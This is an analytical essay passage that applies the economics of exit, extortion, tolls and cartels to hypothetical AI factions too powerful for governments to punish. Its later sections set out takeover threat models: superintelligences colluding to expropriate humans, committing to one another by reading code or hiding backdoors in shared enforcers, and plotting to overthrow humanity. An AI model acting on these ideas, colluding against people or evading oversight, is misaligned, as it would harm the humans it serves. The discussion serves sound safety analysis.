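Tiebout assumed that people can move freely, know what every town offers and have many towns to choose from. He also assumed that they live on dividends, so nobody gives up a job by moving. Real movers know much less. *Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory* (1992) describes evidence that areas with many local governments supply public goods more efficiently than areas with one, but also evidence that many citizens know little about them. Perhaps a few well-informed movers are enough to keep local governments competing.

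### Stealing everything or skimming

Thompson applies both ideas to AIs too strong for any government to punish. Each AI can take anything from the people in its own area, but nothing from its equally strong rivals. In every period, the local AI can buy people's zinc, steal all of it, or *skim*, which means taking little enough that people stay. If it ever steals everything, people permanently move part of their zinc production to a rival's area.

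Thompson assumes that the AI gains most by stealing everything, less by skimming, less still from what it can take in each period after people have fled, and least by paying for the zinc. The AI therefore never trades, and the best outcome people can hope for is skimming.

An AI with discount factor δ compares

skimming in every period: T / (1 − δ)
stealing everything now: S + δ × s / (1 − δ).

Skimming is at least as good when

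δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s).

With S = 100, T = 30 and s = 10, skimming is worth at least as much to the AI as stealing if its discount factor is at least 0.78. At 0.9, skimming is worth 300 and stealing is worth 190. If people can take less of their production with them, so that s is 25, the threshold rises to 0.93. An AI with a discount factor of 0.9 then takes everything, because stealing is worth 325 and skimming is still worth 300.

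Thompson expects these AIs to be patient, since an AI with backups has no natural lifespan. He therefore warns against a proposal from some safety researchers to build AIs that care only about the near future, in the hope that they will seek less power. In his model, a short-sighted AI that became very powerful anyway would be the most destructive kind.

However, rivalry can make even a long-lived AI act as if it were impatient. As with cartels, a 20 percent chance of defeat in each period lowers a discount factor of 0.9 to an effective 0.72, below the 0.78 the AI needs to prefer skimming. Olson similarly argues that a dictator with no reason to consider his subjects' future output has the incentives of a roving bandit. The threat to leave therefore works best against rivals that want each other's people but can't seize each other's territory.

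### Captives and sales on credit

Thompson next considers people who can't leave, perhaps because the AIs collude or because one is much stronger than the rest. The AI then has a stationary bandit's reason to hold back, because people produce less in later periods if it takes everything. This again makes s smaller than T, so a patient AI taxes people instead. It might even commit to a fixed tax or a cap on its share so that people invest more.

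In this argument, Thompson counts slavery as a way of avoiding the worst outcome, reasoning that a patient AI that enslaved people would give them food, health care and education if that increased what it could take from them in the long run.

Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Olson's argument treats the ruler as something like a profit-maximizer, and names Stalin and Mao as stationary bandits who don't fit. An AI with clear goals might calculate more consistently than a dictator. But if people's output didn't help it get what it wanted, calculating well wouldn't lead it to protect them.

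In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People respond by producing just enough to live on. The AI can't steal zinc that nobody has mined, so if it wants more, it has to pay in advance. It does so if its discount factor between payment and delivery is at least

(gain from ignoring people) / (gain from buying the zinc).

If ignoring people is worth 40 to the AI and the zinc is worth 50, it needs a discount factor of at least 0.8.

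Thompson says people are worse off here than under an AI that taxes them every year, but his payoffs suggest the opposite. People who sell on credit get the full gain from trade, their best result in any of the cases, while people who are taxed or skimmed lose something in every period. The surprising result depends on the AI being able to steal zinc but unable to make people mine it. If it could force them to work, it would have no reason to pay in advance.

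### Whether exit is enough

Thompson concludes that full predation, in which an AI takes everything, can happen only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave it, and it is impatient.

His own formula doesn't support this for exit. Suppose everyone can flee with all their production, so that s is zero. The AI in the example still needs a discount factor of at least 0.7 to prefer skimming. With a discount factor of 0.5, it would steal everything in the first period and then rule an empty area. Its former subjects would be better off afterward than if they had been trapped, but they would reach the rival's border with nothing. Once punishment has failed, only the AI's patience prevents the first theft, though people's ability to leave reduces how much patience is needed.

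The model also doesn't show that a patient AI takes less when it has rivals. The condition for skimming under rivalry has the same form as the condition for taxing captives, and Thompson uses the same symbol for what people lose in both cases. People do better with a rival nearby only after a theft, because Thompson assumes the rival steals less than the local AI. A footnote suggests that the rival might want less zinc, be more benevolent, or be better at stealing. In the market for medical advice, by contrast, competition lowered prices even though the sellers were identical.

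The model could include that kind of competition. Suppose two identical AIs announced what share they would take and people moved to whichever took less. Each would undercut the other until its share barely covered the cost of having people there, unless the two colluded. Two identical sellers can sustain a cartel if their discount factor is at least 0.5, so any AI patient enough to skim in the example is also patient enough to collude with one rival over how much to skim. Whether it did would depend on whether the two could settle on a share, just as sellers in a cartel have to settle on a price.

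### When people's output, land or labor can be replaced

The threat to leave works only if the AI loses output when people go. If the output is electricity from a solar field, the owners can flee but the panels stay, and s is nearly as large as S. Once s reaches T, no discount factor is high enough to make the AI skim. A programmer who works online is in a much better position, because she can take all her future work to a rival without moving house. The same faction might therefore take a small part of her earnings and all the land of a neighbor who owns a solar field.

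Thompson also assumes that people take up no land the AI wants. If the AI could earn 40 a year by covering their farms with computers and only 30 by skimming, it would gain by clearing them off the land, no matter how patient it was.

Thompson thinks a very capable AI would still value human output because of comparative advantage. But comparative advantage gives the AI a reason to keep people only while replacing them would cost it more than it would gain.

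Being able to replace people also weakens the link between an AI's patience and its willingness to spare them. Suppose the AI in the example, with s equal to 10, could build machines for 160 that would earn it 40 a year in place of the people. If it takes everything people have, worth 100, and builds the machines, it is 90 worse off this year than if it had skimmed 30, but 10 better off every later year. That is worthwhile if its discount factor is at least 0.9.

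| Discount factor | Value of skimming | Value of stealing | Value of replacing people | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 100 | 123 | 33 | Steal |
| 0.85 | 200 | 157 | 167 | Skim |
| 0.95 | 600 | 290 | 700 | Replace |

People keep something only under the AI in the middle row. Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it may exist for a very long time, but that would then be a reason to worry.

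### Why rulers stop people from leaving

Leaving also requires a rival willing to let people in and a current ruler unable to keep them. A rival would welcome refugees only if they produced more than they used, and the more they produced, the more reason their current ruler would have to keep them. Even a welcoming place can fill up, and Tiebout assumed that towns at their best size keep their population constant, for instance through zoning.

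*The Causes of Slavery* (Domar 1969) explains how Russian peasants became serfs. From the late fifteenth century, Moscow fought long wars against its neighbors and couldn't pay its soldiers from taxes, so it gave them land to live on. Land was plentiful and peasants were scarce, so the land was worth little without people to work it. Powerful nobles lured peasants away by offering them privileges and protection. Other peasants left for better soil along the Volga, which Russia had begun to conquer in 1552. Under pressure from the soldiers, the government gradually took away the peasants' right to move. They had been free before 1550, and a hundred years later they were serfs.

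Domar argues that free land, free peasants and a class of non-working landowners can't all exist together. If peasants can take up their own land, a landowner has to pay them nearly everything they produce, which leaves no rent. If the state ties them to the land, employers can no longer compete for them, and the landowner can take everything above what they need to survive.

Rivalry between states helped cause this outcome. Moscow spent 50 of the 103 years from 1492 to 1595 at war with Poland-Lithuania and Sweden, and those wars created its need for soldiers who lived off peasants. AI factions that feared one another might likewise try harder to keep useful people from leaving.

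Labor was also scarce in England after the Black Death of 1348, yet serfdom did not return. Domar admits that his economic model can't explain this and turns to politics. Lords who had lost most of their peasants probably wanted people to be free to move, while lords who had lost few did not, so they couldn't unite to press the government. VoxEU's *Labour scarcity and labour coercion* reports that the historians Postan, North and Thomas instead argued that the plague weakened serfdom because vacant holdings gave peasants somewhere else to go.

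Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, combine the two accounts in one model. An employer spends money on "guns", which stand for guards, confiscated identity papers, friendly courts and anything else that makes refusing a job worse for the worker. If a worker could earn 30 elsewhere and the guns would reduce her gain from leaving by 20, she accepts any job worth more than 10. Scarce labor raises the price of what workers produce, so employers gain more by coercing them, but it also improves workers' prospects elsewhere, which makes coercion less worthwhile. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that the price effect was probably stronger in Eastern Europe, where forced labor spread as the population fell.

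Two other results of their model matter for people who hope to flee to a rival AI. A worker who escapes may end up with another employer who uses force, so her prospects depend on how much coercion there is across the whole economy. More productive employers also coerce more. An employer who wants a lot of effort has to pay often for good results, and threats let him avoid some of those payments. When employers can use force, workers are therefore worse off with a more productive one, whereas in the earlier wage example a highly productive single buyer paid workers more than less productive rivals would have.

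Klein and Ogilvie, in *Was Domar Right?*, tested the effect of scarce labor on coercion in 11,349 serf villages in Bohemia in 1757. Villages with more land per worker had more coercion overall, though the effect weakened as land per worker rose. All of these villagers were already serfs, so the result is better evidence of how harshly lords used their power than of how they got it.

Domar also describes how bondage can end as a population grows and wages fall to subsistence. A free worker then costs hardly more than a slave, so owners let their slaves go. They become free, he writes, "provided they stay poor". Suppose a woman produces 30 a year and needs 15 to live, so whoever controls her can take up to 15. A faction that can guard her for 5 will do so, and a rival would also gain by taking her in. If machines cut the value of her output to 17, the faction can take at most 2, which is less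 than the cost of guarding her. She could then leave, but a rival would also gain at most 2 by taking her in, and nothing once her output was worth only 15.

### Laws against hiring workers away

Rulers can also restrict movement by punishing the people who recruit workers. After the American Civil War, cotton planters, railroads and other employers sent agents into the South to recruit newly freed Black workers, according to Trudeau's *Licensing Emigrant Agents and African American Migration*. Southern states responded by requiring these agents to have licenses and by fining people for *enticement*, which meant making an offer to a worker already under contract. Time reported that in Greensboro, North Carolina, a Black man named Charles Hampton had to pay $500 for "secretly enticing" ten laborers to take the train to Harrisburg, Pennsylvania.

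Naidu (2010), in *Recruitment Restrictions and Labor Markets*, estimated the effects of the enticement fines, using evidence that included the work histories of farmers in Jefferson County, Arkansas. When a state raised its fine by $13, or about 10 percent, Black sharecroppers became 12 percent less likely to move. Their returns to experience, the extra pay that comes with years of work, fell by 0.6 percent a year.

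The effect on daily farm wages was small, but its exact size is unclear. Naidu reports a loss of 1 cent, or 0.1 percent. Those figures imply a wage of $10 a day, far more than farmhands earned at the time. If they earned about a dollar, a 1-cent loss would be closer to 1 percent.

The fines didn't end competition for workers. *Quotation of the Day* (DBx, 2017), an economics blog post, quotes the economic historian Stanley Lebergott on freed workers who moved for better pay. In the boom of 1867, planters in Mississippi paid 50 percent more than those in South Carolina, and about 20,000 freedmen moved to Mississippi between 1870 and 1880. Landowners in the older states had to raise wages and crop shares to keep their workers. Thompson's model requires that employers elsewhere want the workers and that landowners at home can't fully stop them from leaving, and both were true of these migrants.

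Until 1875, it was a crime in Britain for a worker to break an employment contract. Naidu and Yuchtman, in *Coercive Contract Enforcement Law and the Labor Market*, found that prosecutions in the textile, iron and coal industries rose when demand for labor rose, which is when workers had most to gain by leaving. After Parliament abolished the criminal penalties, wages rose more in the counties that had prosecuted more workers. The law may also have given workers steadier wages, though lower ones. Naidu and Yuchtman argue that employers could offer these because workers couldn't easily leave in good times.

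Fines on recruiters work only if a court can collect them. Factions without a common court could still agree not to accept each other's refugees, or the strongest faction could threaten any rival that took them in. Either ban would be easier to enforce against people who cross a border than against people who work online, unless the faction the online workers were leaving controlled their internet connection.

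## Several extortionists or one: tolls, protection money and truces

Someone who can't escape one faction may be within reach of several. Having more than one helps her if she can choose which one to pay, but hurts her if she has to pay them all.

### Two toll-takers on one road

Suppose tolls cost nothing to collect, and the number of people who use a road each day is

travelers = 100 − total toll.

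A single toll-taker earns the most by charging 50. Fifty people travel, and their surplus is ½ × 50 × 50 = 1,250.

If a second toll-taker sets up farther along the same road, every traveler has to pay both. If each charged 25, the total would still be 50 and each would earn 1,250. But either could earn 1,406 by raising its toll to 37.5, although only 37.5 people would then travel and the other's income would fall to 938. Because each ignores the loss it causes the other, both end up charging 33.3. Travelers pay 66.7 in total, and their surplus falls to 556. The toll-takers are worse off too, each earning 1,111 instead of 1,250.

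If the two toll-takers controlled separate roads to the same town, travelers would take the cheaper road. The toll-takers would undercut each other, as the competing sellers of medical advice did, until the toll reached zero.

| | Total toll | Travelers | Travelers' surplus | Toll-takers' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One toll-taker | 50 | 50 | 1,250 | 2,500 |
| Two on the same road | 66.7 | 33.3 | 556 | 2,222 |
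| Five on the same road | 83.3 | 16.7 | 139 | 1,389 |
| Two on rival roads | 0 | 100 | 5,000 | 0 |

Whatever the others charge, a toll-taker on a shared road earns the most when its own toll equals the number of people who still travel. With n toll-takers, the total toll is therefore n × (100 − total toll), which gives

total toll = 100n / (n + 1).

As n grows, the total approaches 100 and the road empties.

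Economists call this *double marginalization*, because each independent seller or toll-taker adds its own margin on top of the others'. Most credit the idea to Spengler's *Vertical Integration and Antitrust Policy* (1950). Linnemer's *Doubling Back on Double Marginalization* (2022) traces it to Antoine Augustin Cournot, who in 1838 analyzed two monopolists selling the copper and zinc needed to make brass. A year later, the engineer Charles Ellet reached the same result for canals and railways. He calculated that splitting a line between two companies would raise the toll by one third, as in the example, where it rises from 50 to 66.7. Cournot and Ellet both concluded that a merger would benefit the companies and their customers.

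Cartels usually hurt customers, but a cartel of toll-takers on a shared road would therefore help travelers. If the two toll-takers colluded, they would cut the total toll to 50, and travelers' surplus would more than double. Like any cartel, they would have to deter cheating, but here a member would cheat by charging more than agreed instead of less.

The total toll also depends on how the toll-takers set their prices. The economist Francis Edgeworth pointed out in 1897 that one might commit to its price before the other. In the example, the first would charge 50 and the second 25, for a total of 75, and travelers would keep only 313. Bargaining may leave both toll-takers and travelers better off. Spulber (2017), in *Complementary Monopolies and Bargaining*, analyzes monopolists who sell inputs that a buyer needs together. When they bargain with buyers instead of posting prices, they reach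 the outcome that maximizes their joint profit, which in the example is a total toll of 50.

Shleifer and Vishny (1993), in *Corruption*, applied this reasoning to bribery and argued that corruption is especially high where a weak government doesn't control its own agencies. A merchant who needs stamps from five offices, where each official sets his own bribe, is like a traveler who passes five tolls. A dictator who controlled all five offices would probably demand less in total, because he would lose all five bribes if the merchant gave up.

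### Bribes on the road to Aceh

In *The Simple Economics of Extortion*, Olken and Barron (2009) tested this idea using bribes paid by truck drivers in the Indonesian province of Aceh, where the end of a 30-year civil war suddenly reduced the number of people collecting them. Between November 2005 and July 2006, local surveyors rode along on 304 trips and recorded more than 6,000 illegal payments to police, soldiers and weigh station attendants. Drivers usually traveled with an assistant, so the surveyors did not stand out.

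Illegal payments averaged $40 a trip, about 13 percent of the trip's total cost and more than the driver and his assistant earned. At a typical checkpoint the driver handed over about a dollar or less, or a packet or two of cigarettes, and drove on. Officers mentioned a specific violation in fewer than one in 200 of these payments. Drivers who refused to pay risked a beating, a long delay or a ticket that would mean several days in court.

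The trucks crossed two provinces, Aceh and neighboring North Sumatra. Under the peace agreement, the government withdrew more than 31,000 of the 55,000 soldiers and police in Aceh but left those in North Sumatra in place. On the road from the town of Meulaboh, a truck passed about 31 checkpoints in Aceh at the start of the study and two or three at the end, while the number in North Sumatra stayed at about 12.

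For every 1 percent drop in the number of checkpoints along the whole route, the average bribe at a North Sumatran checkpoint then rose by roughly 0.5 to 0.8 percent. If custom alone had fixed the bribes, they wouldn't have changed. If one commander had set every bribe on the road, they would have risen by 1 percent, because he would have wanted the same total from each truck however many officers collected it. Bribes set by independent officers should rise by an amount in between.

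Most of these estimates were too imprecise to rule out a single commander. Olken and Barron compared districts within Aceh, where troops left at different times, and found better evidence that officers acted independently. When the number of checkpoints in a district fell by 1 percent, total payments there fell by about 0.6 or 0.7 percent, whereas a district commander would have kept the total the same. Using only the changes caused by troop withdrawals gave higher and much less precise estimates.

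Olken and Barron estimate that the number of checkpoints on the two main routes fell by 80 percent, from 90 to 18, but that drivers' payments at checkpoints fell by only 51 percent.

The toll formula predicts the direction of these changes, but its estimates of how much independent officers take are far too high. The total toll would be 98.9 with 90 toll-takers and 94.7 with 18, so almost nobody would drive in either case. In fact, drivers kept driving, and the bribes were a modest share of their costs. Olken and Barron calculate that the officers had very little bargaining power and call the reason a puzzle. They suggest that officers may hold back because larger bribes could provoke a political backlash that closes every checkpoint. About two weeks after the researchers presented early results at a press conference, the number of checkpoints in Aceh fell by more than a quarter. AI factions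 that didn't fear voters, newspapers or police might charge tolls closer to those the formula predicts.

An officer's strength and his place on the road also affected how much he could take. Payments were about 17 percent higher when he visibly carried a gun and about 5 percent higher for each additional officer at the checkpoint.

An officer at a later checkpoint can take more because the driver has fewer bribes left to pay. Suppose a cargo is worth 100 on arrival and nothing before, and each of two officers can claim half of what the driver still stands to gain. At the last checkpoint the driver stands to gain 100, so the officer takes 50. At the first, the driver expects to lose that 50 later, so he has only 50 to bargain over and the officer takes 25. On the Meulaboh road, payments rose by about 16 percent from the start of a trip to the end, but the other main route showed no clear pattern,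 perhaps because some of its trucks stopped at cities along the way. By this reasoning, a faction that controlled people's bank accounts could take more from their wages than one that controlled the road to work.

### A truce between gangs in El Salvador

The Aceh truckers also paid *protection money*, a regular payment to prevent harm, often harm the collector would otherwise do. Most trucking firms paid a criminal organization every month, and those that didn't risked having their trucks hijacked. In El Salvador, two gangs, MS-13 and Barrio 18, demanded such payments from most businesses. They also fought each other for the territory where they collected, which was a large part of why the country had the world's highest murder rate in 2015, at 103 per 100,000 people.

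On March 26, 2016, the gangs' leaders unexpectedly announced a pact to stop invading one another's territory and attacking one another's members. A 12-member committee would settle disputes over boundaries. Homicides fell by nearly half over the next three months and stayed near that level through 2019.

Brown, Montero and colleagues (2023), in *Market Structure and Extortion*, used the pact to measure what happens to victims when extortionists stop competing. A large distributor of medicines and consumer goods gave them its records of 51,576 payments to gangs between March 2012 and March 2019. When a gang stopped one of its trucks, the driver phoned the company's security team, which confirmed the amount with the gang's representative and logged it. Payments ranged from 50 cents to $140. Trucks that paid were charged an average of $16 a day, about half of what the company spent on the driver's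 labor.

The distributor could not choose which gang to pay, because each shop stood in one gang's territory and the payment bought the right to deliver there. Gangs competed for territory but not on the price of protection, so a shop gained nothing from a rival gang across the street that it couldn't switch to. The trucks also did not face a chain of tolls like the one in Aceh. They could usually cross a gang's territory without paying if they made no delivery there, and the amount they paid in one place had little to do with how many times they paid elsewhere on the route.

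Brown and colleagues compared two kinds of municipality. In some, both gangs had been killing people in the three years before the pact, which suggests that they were competing there. In others, a single gang had committed nearly all the gang homicides, so a pact with its rival changed little. Payments had followed similar trends in both kinds of municipality before the pact, but afterward they rose 20 to 25 percent more in the contested ones. The increase was gradual and became clear about four months after the pact.

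The number of payments did not change, so the gangs were collecting more each time. The increase was about 35 percent in more developed municipalities and too small to distinguish from zero in less developed ones. Brown and colleagues found similar increases when they identified the contested areas from prison records instead of homicides, and when they accounted for a police campaign in some places.

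Extortion was higher where the gangs competed more, because both wanted the richest areas. A simple comparison of places would therefore have wrongly suggested that competition raised extortion. Rival AI factions might also compete hardest where people have the most worth taking, so high payments in contested places wouldn't show that competition had raised them.

### Why fighting lowered payments

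In Brown and colleagues' model, fighting a rival makes it more expensive to collect extortion. A gang has a limited number of members, and those who patrol a border can't also watch deliveries or threaten shopkeepers. The toll example can show the effect. Suppose a gang has a town to itself, and fighting over the border makes each unit it adds to its toll cost 20 to enforce. It then earns

toll × (100 − toll) − 20 × toll,

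which is highest at a toll of 40. When the fighting stops and enforcement costs nothing, the gang charges 50, which is 25 percent more. Travelers' surplus falls from 1,800 to 1,250.

There is some direct evidence that the Salvadoran gangs moved their efforts in this way. After the pact, arrests of gang members for making threats rose in the contested areas, while arrests for threats unrelated to gangs did not. Trucks also seem to have taken longer between paying the gang and making the delivery, which could mean the gangs haggled for more.

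Fighting therefore protected payers only by distracting the people who robbed them. No gang had to lower its demands to keep victims from choosing a rival.

### Who paid for the truce

The distributor passed the cost on to shops. After the pact, its margin on deliveries nearest to an extortion payment rose by about 12 percent, enough to recover nearly a dollar for each extra dollar it paid to gangs. The margin rose less on deliveries farther away. Margins rose most on staple foods, which people keep buying when prices go up, and did not rise significantly on toiletries.

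Pharmacy records show that customers also paid more, with retail drug prices rising by about 8 percent in the contested areas compared with the others. Prices of drugs from other distributors rose just as much, so the effect was not limited to one company. Hospital visits for chronic conditions that those drugs control, such as diabetes, rose by about 9 percent, while visits for all conditions together did not change significantly. Some patients may have no longer been able to afford to take their medicine regularly, though the hospital records don't show what any patient took.

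The pact also saved lives. Brown and colleagues used published estimates of the monetary value of a life to calculate roughly that the extra extortion canceled much of the benefit of fewer homicides, and perhaps all of it. The result depends heavily on the value assigned to a life. The gains and losses also went to different people. Most of the decline was in violence between the gangs, so many of those spared were probably gang members, whereas higher prices for food and medicine affected everyone who shopped in the contested areas.

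Salvadorans had doubted an earlier truce, which the government negotiated in 2012. In a 2013 survey, 47 percent said it mainly helped the gangs and 16 percent said it helped the public.

In the toll example, the war between gangs leaves travelers with 550 more surplus than the truce does. They should still prefer the truce if the harm they suffer from stray bullets and burned shops exceeds 550.

### Which case rival AIs would resemble

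AI factions that could take what they wanted might divide people among themselves by territory, make claims on the same people, or compete for people who could choose among them. Among human extortionists, which of these happens seems to depend mainly on whether a group can keep other groups away from the people who pay it.

Suppose two factions can each shut down a town's water pumps over the internet. If each can also block the other's attacks, the town can hire whichever charges less for protection, so the two have to compete on price. If neither can block the other, the town has to pay both, like a traveller on a road with two toll-takers. A third faction with the same ability would raise the total toll from 66.7 to 75.

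Whether people face one extortionist or several may therefore depend on the kind of harm. Guards can hold a mine or a dam against rivals, so factions that want physical resources would probably end up with territories. Software attacks can come from anywhere and are often hard to stop, so several factions are more likely to demand payment from the same people. Those overlapping demands could be worst if factions came and went like Olson's roving bandits.

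Where claims overlap, people would want the factions to collude, which contradicts the premise that humans are safer when factions can't easily do so. But collusion benefits people because toll-takers who collude charge less to attract more traffic. If people had to pay for something they couldn't do without, such as drinking water, a cartel would gain nothing by charging them less. A single faction would already take nearly everything they had, so two could hardly take more.

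A government that still collected taxes would add to the tolls people paid. If factions took a share of what people earned, and the government ignored the effect of its taxes on the factions' income, people would work less and keep less than if either collected alone. A government that cared about its citizens could lower its taxes to make up for this, but the factions might respond by taking more.

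Rivalry lowered extortion payments in El Salvador, but it might not do so among AI factions with separate territories. The Salvadoran gangs had a limited number of members to divide between fighting and collecting. An AI faction could copy its software to do both, although it might lack the computers to run all the copies. If fighting took nothing away from collecting, people would pay as much as under a truce and also suffer the damage from the fighting. They could even pay more. Brown and colleagues note that a truce could in principle reduce extortion if gangs extort people mainly to fund their battles.

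Factions could also end people's choice between them by agreeing on territories. If two toll roads lead to the same town, their owners might agree that one will serve only travelers from the north and the other only travelers from the south. Each could then charge 50 without discussing prices. The Salvadoran pact, as its leaders announced it, dealt with boundaries and violence, yet payments rose. An agreement on territory may also be easier to police than one on prices, because an invasion is harder to hide than a discount.

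Today, customers can mostly choose freely between AI companies. A subscriber can cancel one assistant and sign up for another, and courts and police would stop either company from punishing her for it. If factions grew strong enough to ignore the courts, she would be free to switch only as long as the faction she left could not reach her to punish her.

One person could face all of these arrangements at once. She might choose between two AI doctors, buy electricity from the only faction in her region, and pay three others not to erase her savings. A general agreement among the factions would probably make her doctor more expensive and end the fighting over her region's power lines. It might also lower the total she pays to protect her savings.

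## Whether an agreement among rival AIs would include humans

A general agreement among AI factions could end the fighting around people and lower the tolls they pay. It could also settle how the factions will divide what people own. English and Dutch companies made such an agreement in 1619, and the nutmeg growers of Banda lost their defenders as a result.

### Why the factions might leave humans out

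Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn about advanced AI, thinks that *superintelligences*, AI systems far more capable than any person, would form a natural coalition that excludes people. There might be a balance of power, but only among the AIs. His argument has four steps:

1. The factions gain more by taking what humans have, or by getting rid of humans, than by leaving them alone.
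2. The factions can make an agreement that each of them expects the others to keep.
3. Humans can't join that agreement on terms worth offering them.
4. No faction does better by siding with humans against the rest.

The first step doesn't require factions to want anyone's house or farm. Yudkowsky points out that people who have built one superintelligence can build another, which would compete with the existing ones for resources. Any cartel worries about new sellers, and here humans would be the source of all of them. Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, objected that stopping people from building AIs would be much easier than killing everyone. That seems right, but people who could no longer build AIs would have lost one of the few things that made them worth bargaining with.

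D'Angelo also compared the AIs to lawyers. Prosecutors and defense lawyers share jargon and deal with each other far more often than with any one defendant, yet the legal system mostly works. Yudkowsky replied that all the lawyers together couldn't easily exterminate everyone else. The state can also punish lawyers for conspiring against their clients.

### What reading each other's code adds to a promise

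Members of a price cartel deal with each other in every period, so they can punish a cheat later. Factions that want to rob people together lack this safeguard, because a seizure happens once and a faction that comes out of it stronger can turn on its partners.

Suppose A and B could together take property worth 100. If both keep their agreement, each gets 50. If one betrays the other, it gets 100 and the other gets nothing. If both try to betray each other, they fight and end up with 25 each. Whatever B does, A gains by betraying it, and the same is true for B, so neither can rely on the other's promise.

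Suppose each faction hands the decision to a program, and each program can read the other before acting. A's program keeps the agreement if B's program is identical to it, and otherwise betrays B. If B submits the same program, both get 50, but if B submits any other program, it gets at most 25. Neither faction gains by switching programs, even though the two will never deal with each other again and no court enforces the agreement.

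Requiring an exact match is fragile, because two programs that behave the same way but are written differently would fight. Computer scientists have therefore designed programs that cooperate when they can prove the other will cooperate too.

The check doesn't have to be perfect either. Suppose a disguised program gets past it with probability q. A cheat then gets 100 if it gets past the check and 25 if it is caught, compared with 50 for keeping the agreement. Cheating does better on average only if q is above one third.

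Thane Ruthenis's post *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* describes a more ambitious version, in which the AIs build a successor whose goals are a weighted sum of their own and hand it everything they have. People couldn't join, because they wouldn't know how to tell whether the successor's code contained their values. If they could tell, they could have built an AI that shared their values and wouldn't need to play several off against each other. Any of the AIs could teach them, but that would only add another party to share with. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, the leading American and Chinese AIs do something similar. They design a new AI that is supposed to keep the peace between the two countries but serves the two AIs instead.

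In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi doubts that such methods would work so well. Like Keppo and colleagues, he points out that neural networks are opaque. He adds that one party could hide a back door in a jointly built enforcer, which a less capable party might be unable to inspect. These are good reasons to doubt that factions would have perfect trust, but in the example they need only a check that catches a disguised program more than two-thirds of the time.

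Yudkowsky also expects superintelligences to reach agreements without exchanging code, by predicting one another. Ruthenis argues that better reasoners make fewer idiosyncratic mistakes and so think more alike, until each can expect the others to choose as it does, much as copies of one model can. But good reasoning leads to the same choice only for those with similar goals and in similar positions, so two factions of unequal strength could reason flawlessly and still choose differently.

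### Who talks to whom

Ruthenis thinks humans would probably lose even without any of this. He believes strong parties exploit weak ones together, despite hating each other, because they talk to each other more often than to the weak.

In his story, two rival nations arrive to colonize a tribe's land. A clever member of the tribe offers each of them help against the other, including knowledge of where to find resources, in return for protection. Each nation takes the offer seriously. But the two nations' envoys meet many times between meetings with the tribe, and they use hints about the tribe's offer as a threat in their own haggling. Soon both nations know about the offer, and the one it was aimed against makes the other a counteroffer that the tribe can't match.

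The tribe hears less than the colonizers do and has less to offer. Better communication would fix only the first disadvantage. People with AI assistants that could negotiate as fast as the factions might learn of the counteroffer in time but still be outbid.

### A faction that sides with humans

The claim that no faction would do better by siding with humans is the easiest to challenge, because a single defector could inform on all the rest, and that might be enough to break the agreement. Two AI researchers, Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, debated the claim in the comments on Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a copy of an essay by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Buterin wants the world's defenses spread among many local authorities and AI systems, so that no single AI controls them. Finnveden objected that AIs with entirely separate histories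 could all turn out to be *misaligned*, wanting something other than what people intended, and could then overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Davidson asked why they would collude with each other rather than with some group of humans.

Suppose n factions plot to seize property worth 100 and share it equally, and each thinks the plot has a probability s of succeeding. Staying in the plot is worth s × 100 / n to each faction, so people can win one over by offering more than that. If s is 0.8, they need to offer more than 40 with two factions but only a little more than 4 with twenty, so a large plot is easier to break than a small one, as with price cartels.

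The other plotters could respond by offering the wavering faction a bigger share. But if a seizure destroys 30 percent of the property, as in the example of the seized harvest, they can offer at most 70 percent. People stand to lose all of it, so they could offer slightly more than 70 percent and still keep almost 30 percent.

That calculation assumes the plotters want only what people own now. The prize is far larger if they want everything that anyone will ever build. Finnveden thinks people are unlikely to make AIs a credible offer of a large share of all future resources, and that giving so much away would be a serious loss. Davidson answers that people wouldn't need to offer that much if the faction cared less and less about each extra resource. A faction that wants ten data centers should prefer a secure ten to a gamble on a thousand. Finnveden agrees, but he worries mainly about factions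 that always want more.

They also disagree about whose promises are more trustworthy. Davidson favors people's promises, because people can make contracts under courts they intend to keep using. He argues that the plotters have reason to distrust one another, since they are planning to break the law and lie, and notes that revolutionaries often turn on one another after they win. Finnveden expects the plotters to make sure each keeps some power over the others afterward, instead of relying on promises. He adds that a few people acting alone would struggle to make a lasting offer, because the rest of humanity might well cancel any legal rights they granted an AI. A large bitcoin wallet might still satisfy a faction with modest wants.

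People also have to believe the informer. Finnveden thinks that beyond some level of ability, people would be unable to judge AIs' arguments about which factions were loyal or which safeguards would leave people in charge. A disloyal faction could then denounce an honest one. Davidson hopes for evidence that people can check, such as a record of an AI trying to copy itself out of its developer's control. He accepts that plotters might choose only schemes too complicated for an informer to explain, but this would at least limit what they could try.

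Buterin would solve the problem of judging by giving people a somewhat weaker AI that works for them and checks the stronger ones' claims. Kokotajlo replies that no such AI exists in his scenario, because the leading company's closest competitor has been racing just as hard, so its AIs are misaligned too. If he is right, rival factions help people only when at least one is trustworthy or wants the reward enough to tell the truth.

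A commenter on Ruthenis's post is more hopeful and expects the factions to split. Those that partly share human values would side with humans, as the democracies allied against the Axis in the Second World War, and the others would form an alliance of convenience. The comparison is encouraging, although the democracies also allied with Stalin, who did not share their values.

Finnveden gives another reason for pessimism. Even if people could prevent a takeover by offering AIs a large share of the future, he thinks they probably would not. AIs might also mishandle their own deals, but developers would keep making them smarter until the AIs got them right. Davidson accepts that AIs would eventually become good at making deals and that people might not, but replies that only a few people have to make the offer.

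Eric Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology, would rather prevent AIs from colluding than reward them for reporting it. He argues that people can use very capable systems without this happening, by giving many different systems narrow, time-limited jobs and having some check the work of others. Yudkowsky thinks it arrogant to expect people to get twenty entities much smarter than themselves to betray one another when all twenty would do better by cooperating. He accepts that weaker systems might fail to cooperate, but asks how they could protect people from the stronger ones that would follow. Drexler answers that they could help people build defenses before the stronger systems arrive.

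### The rules AIs need among themselves

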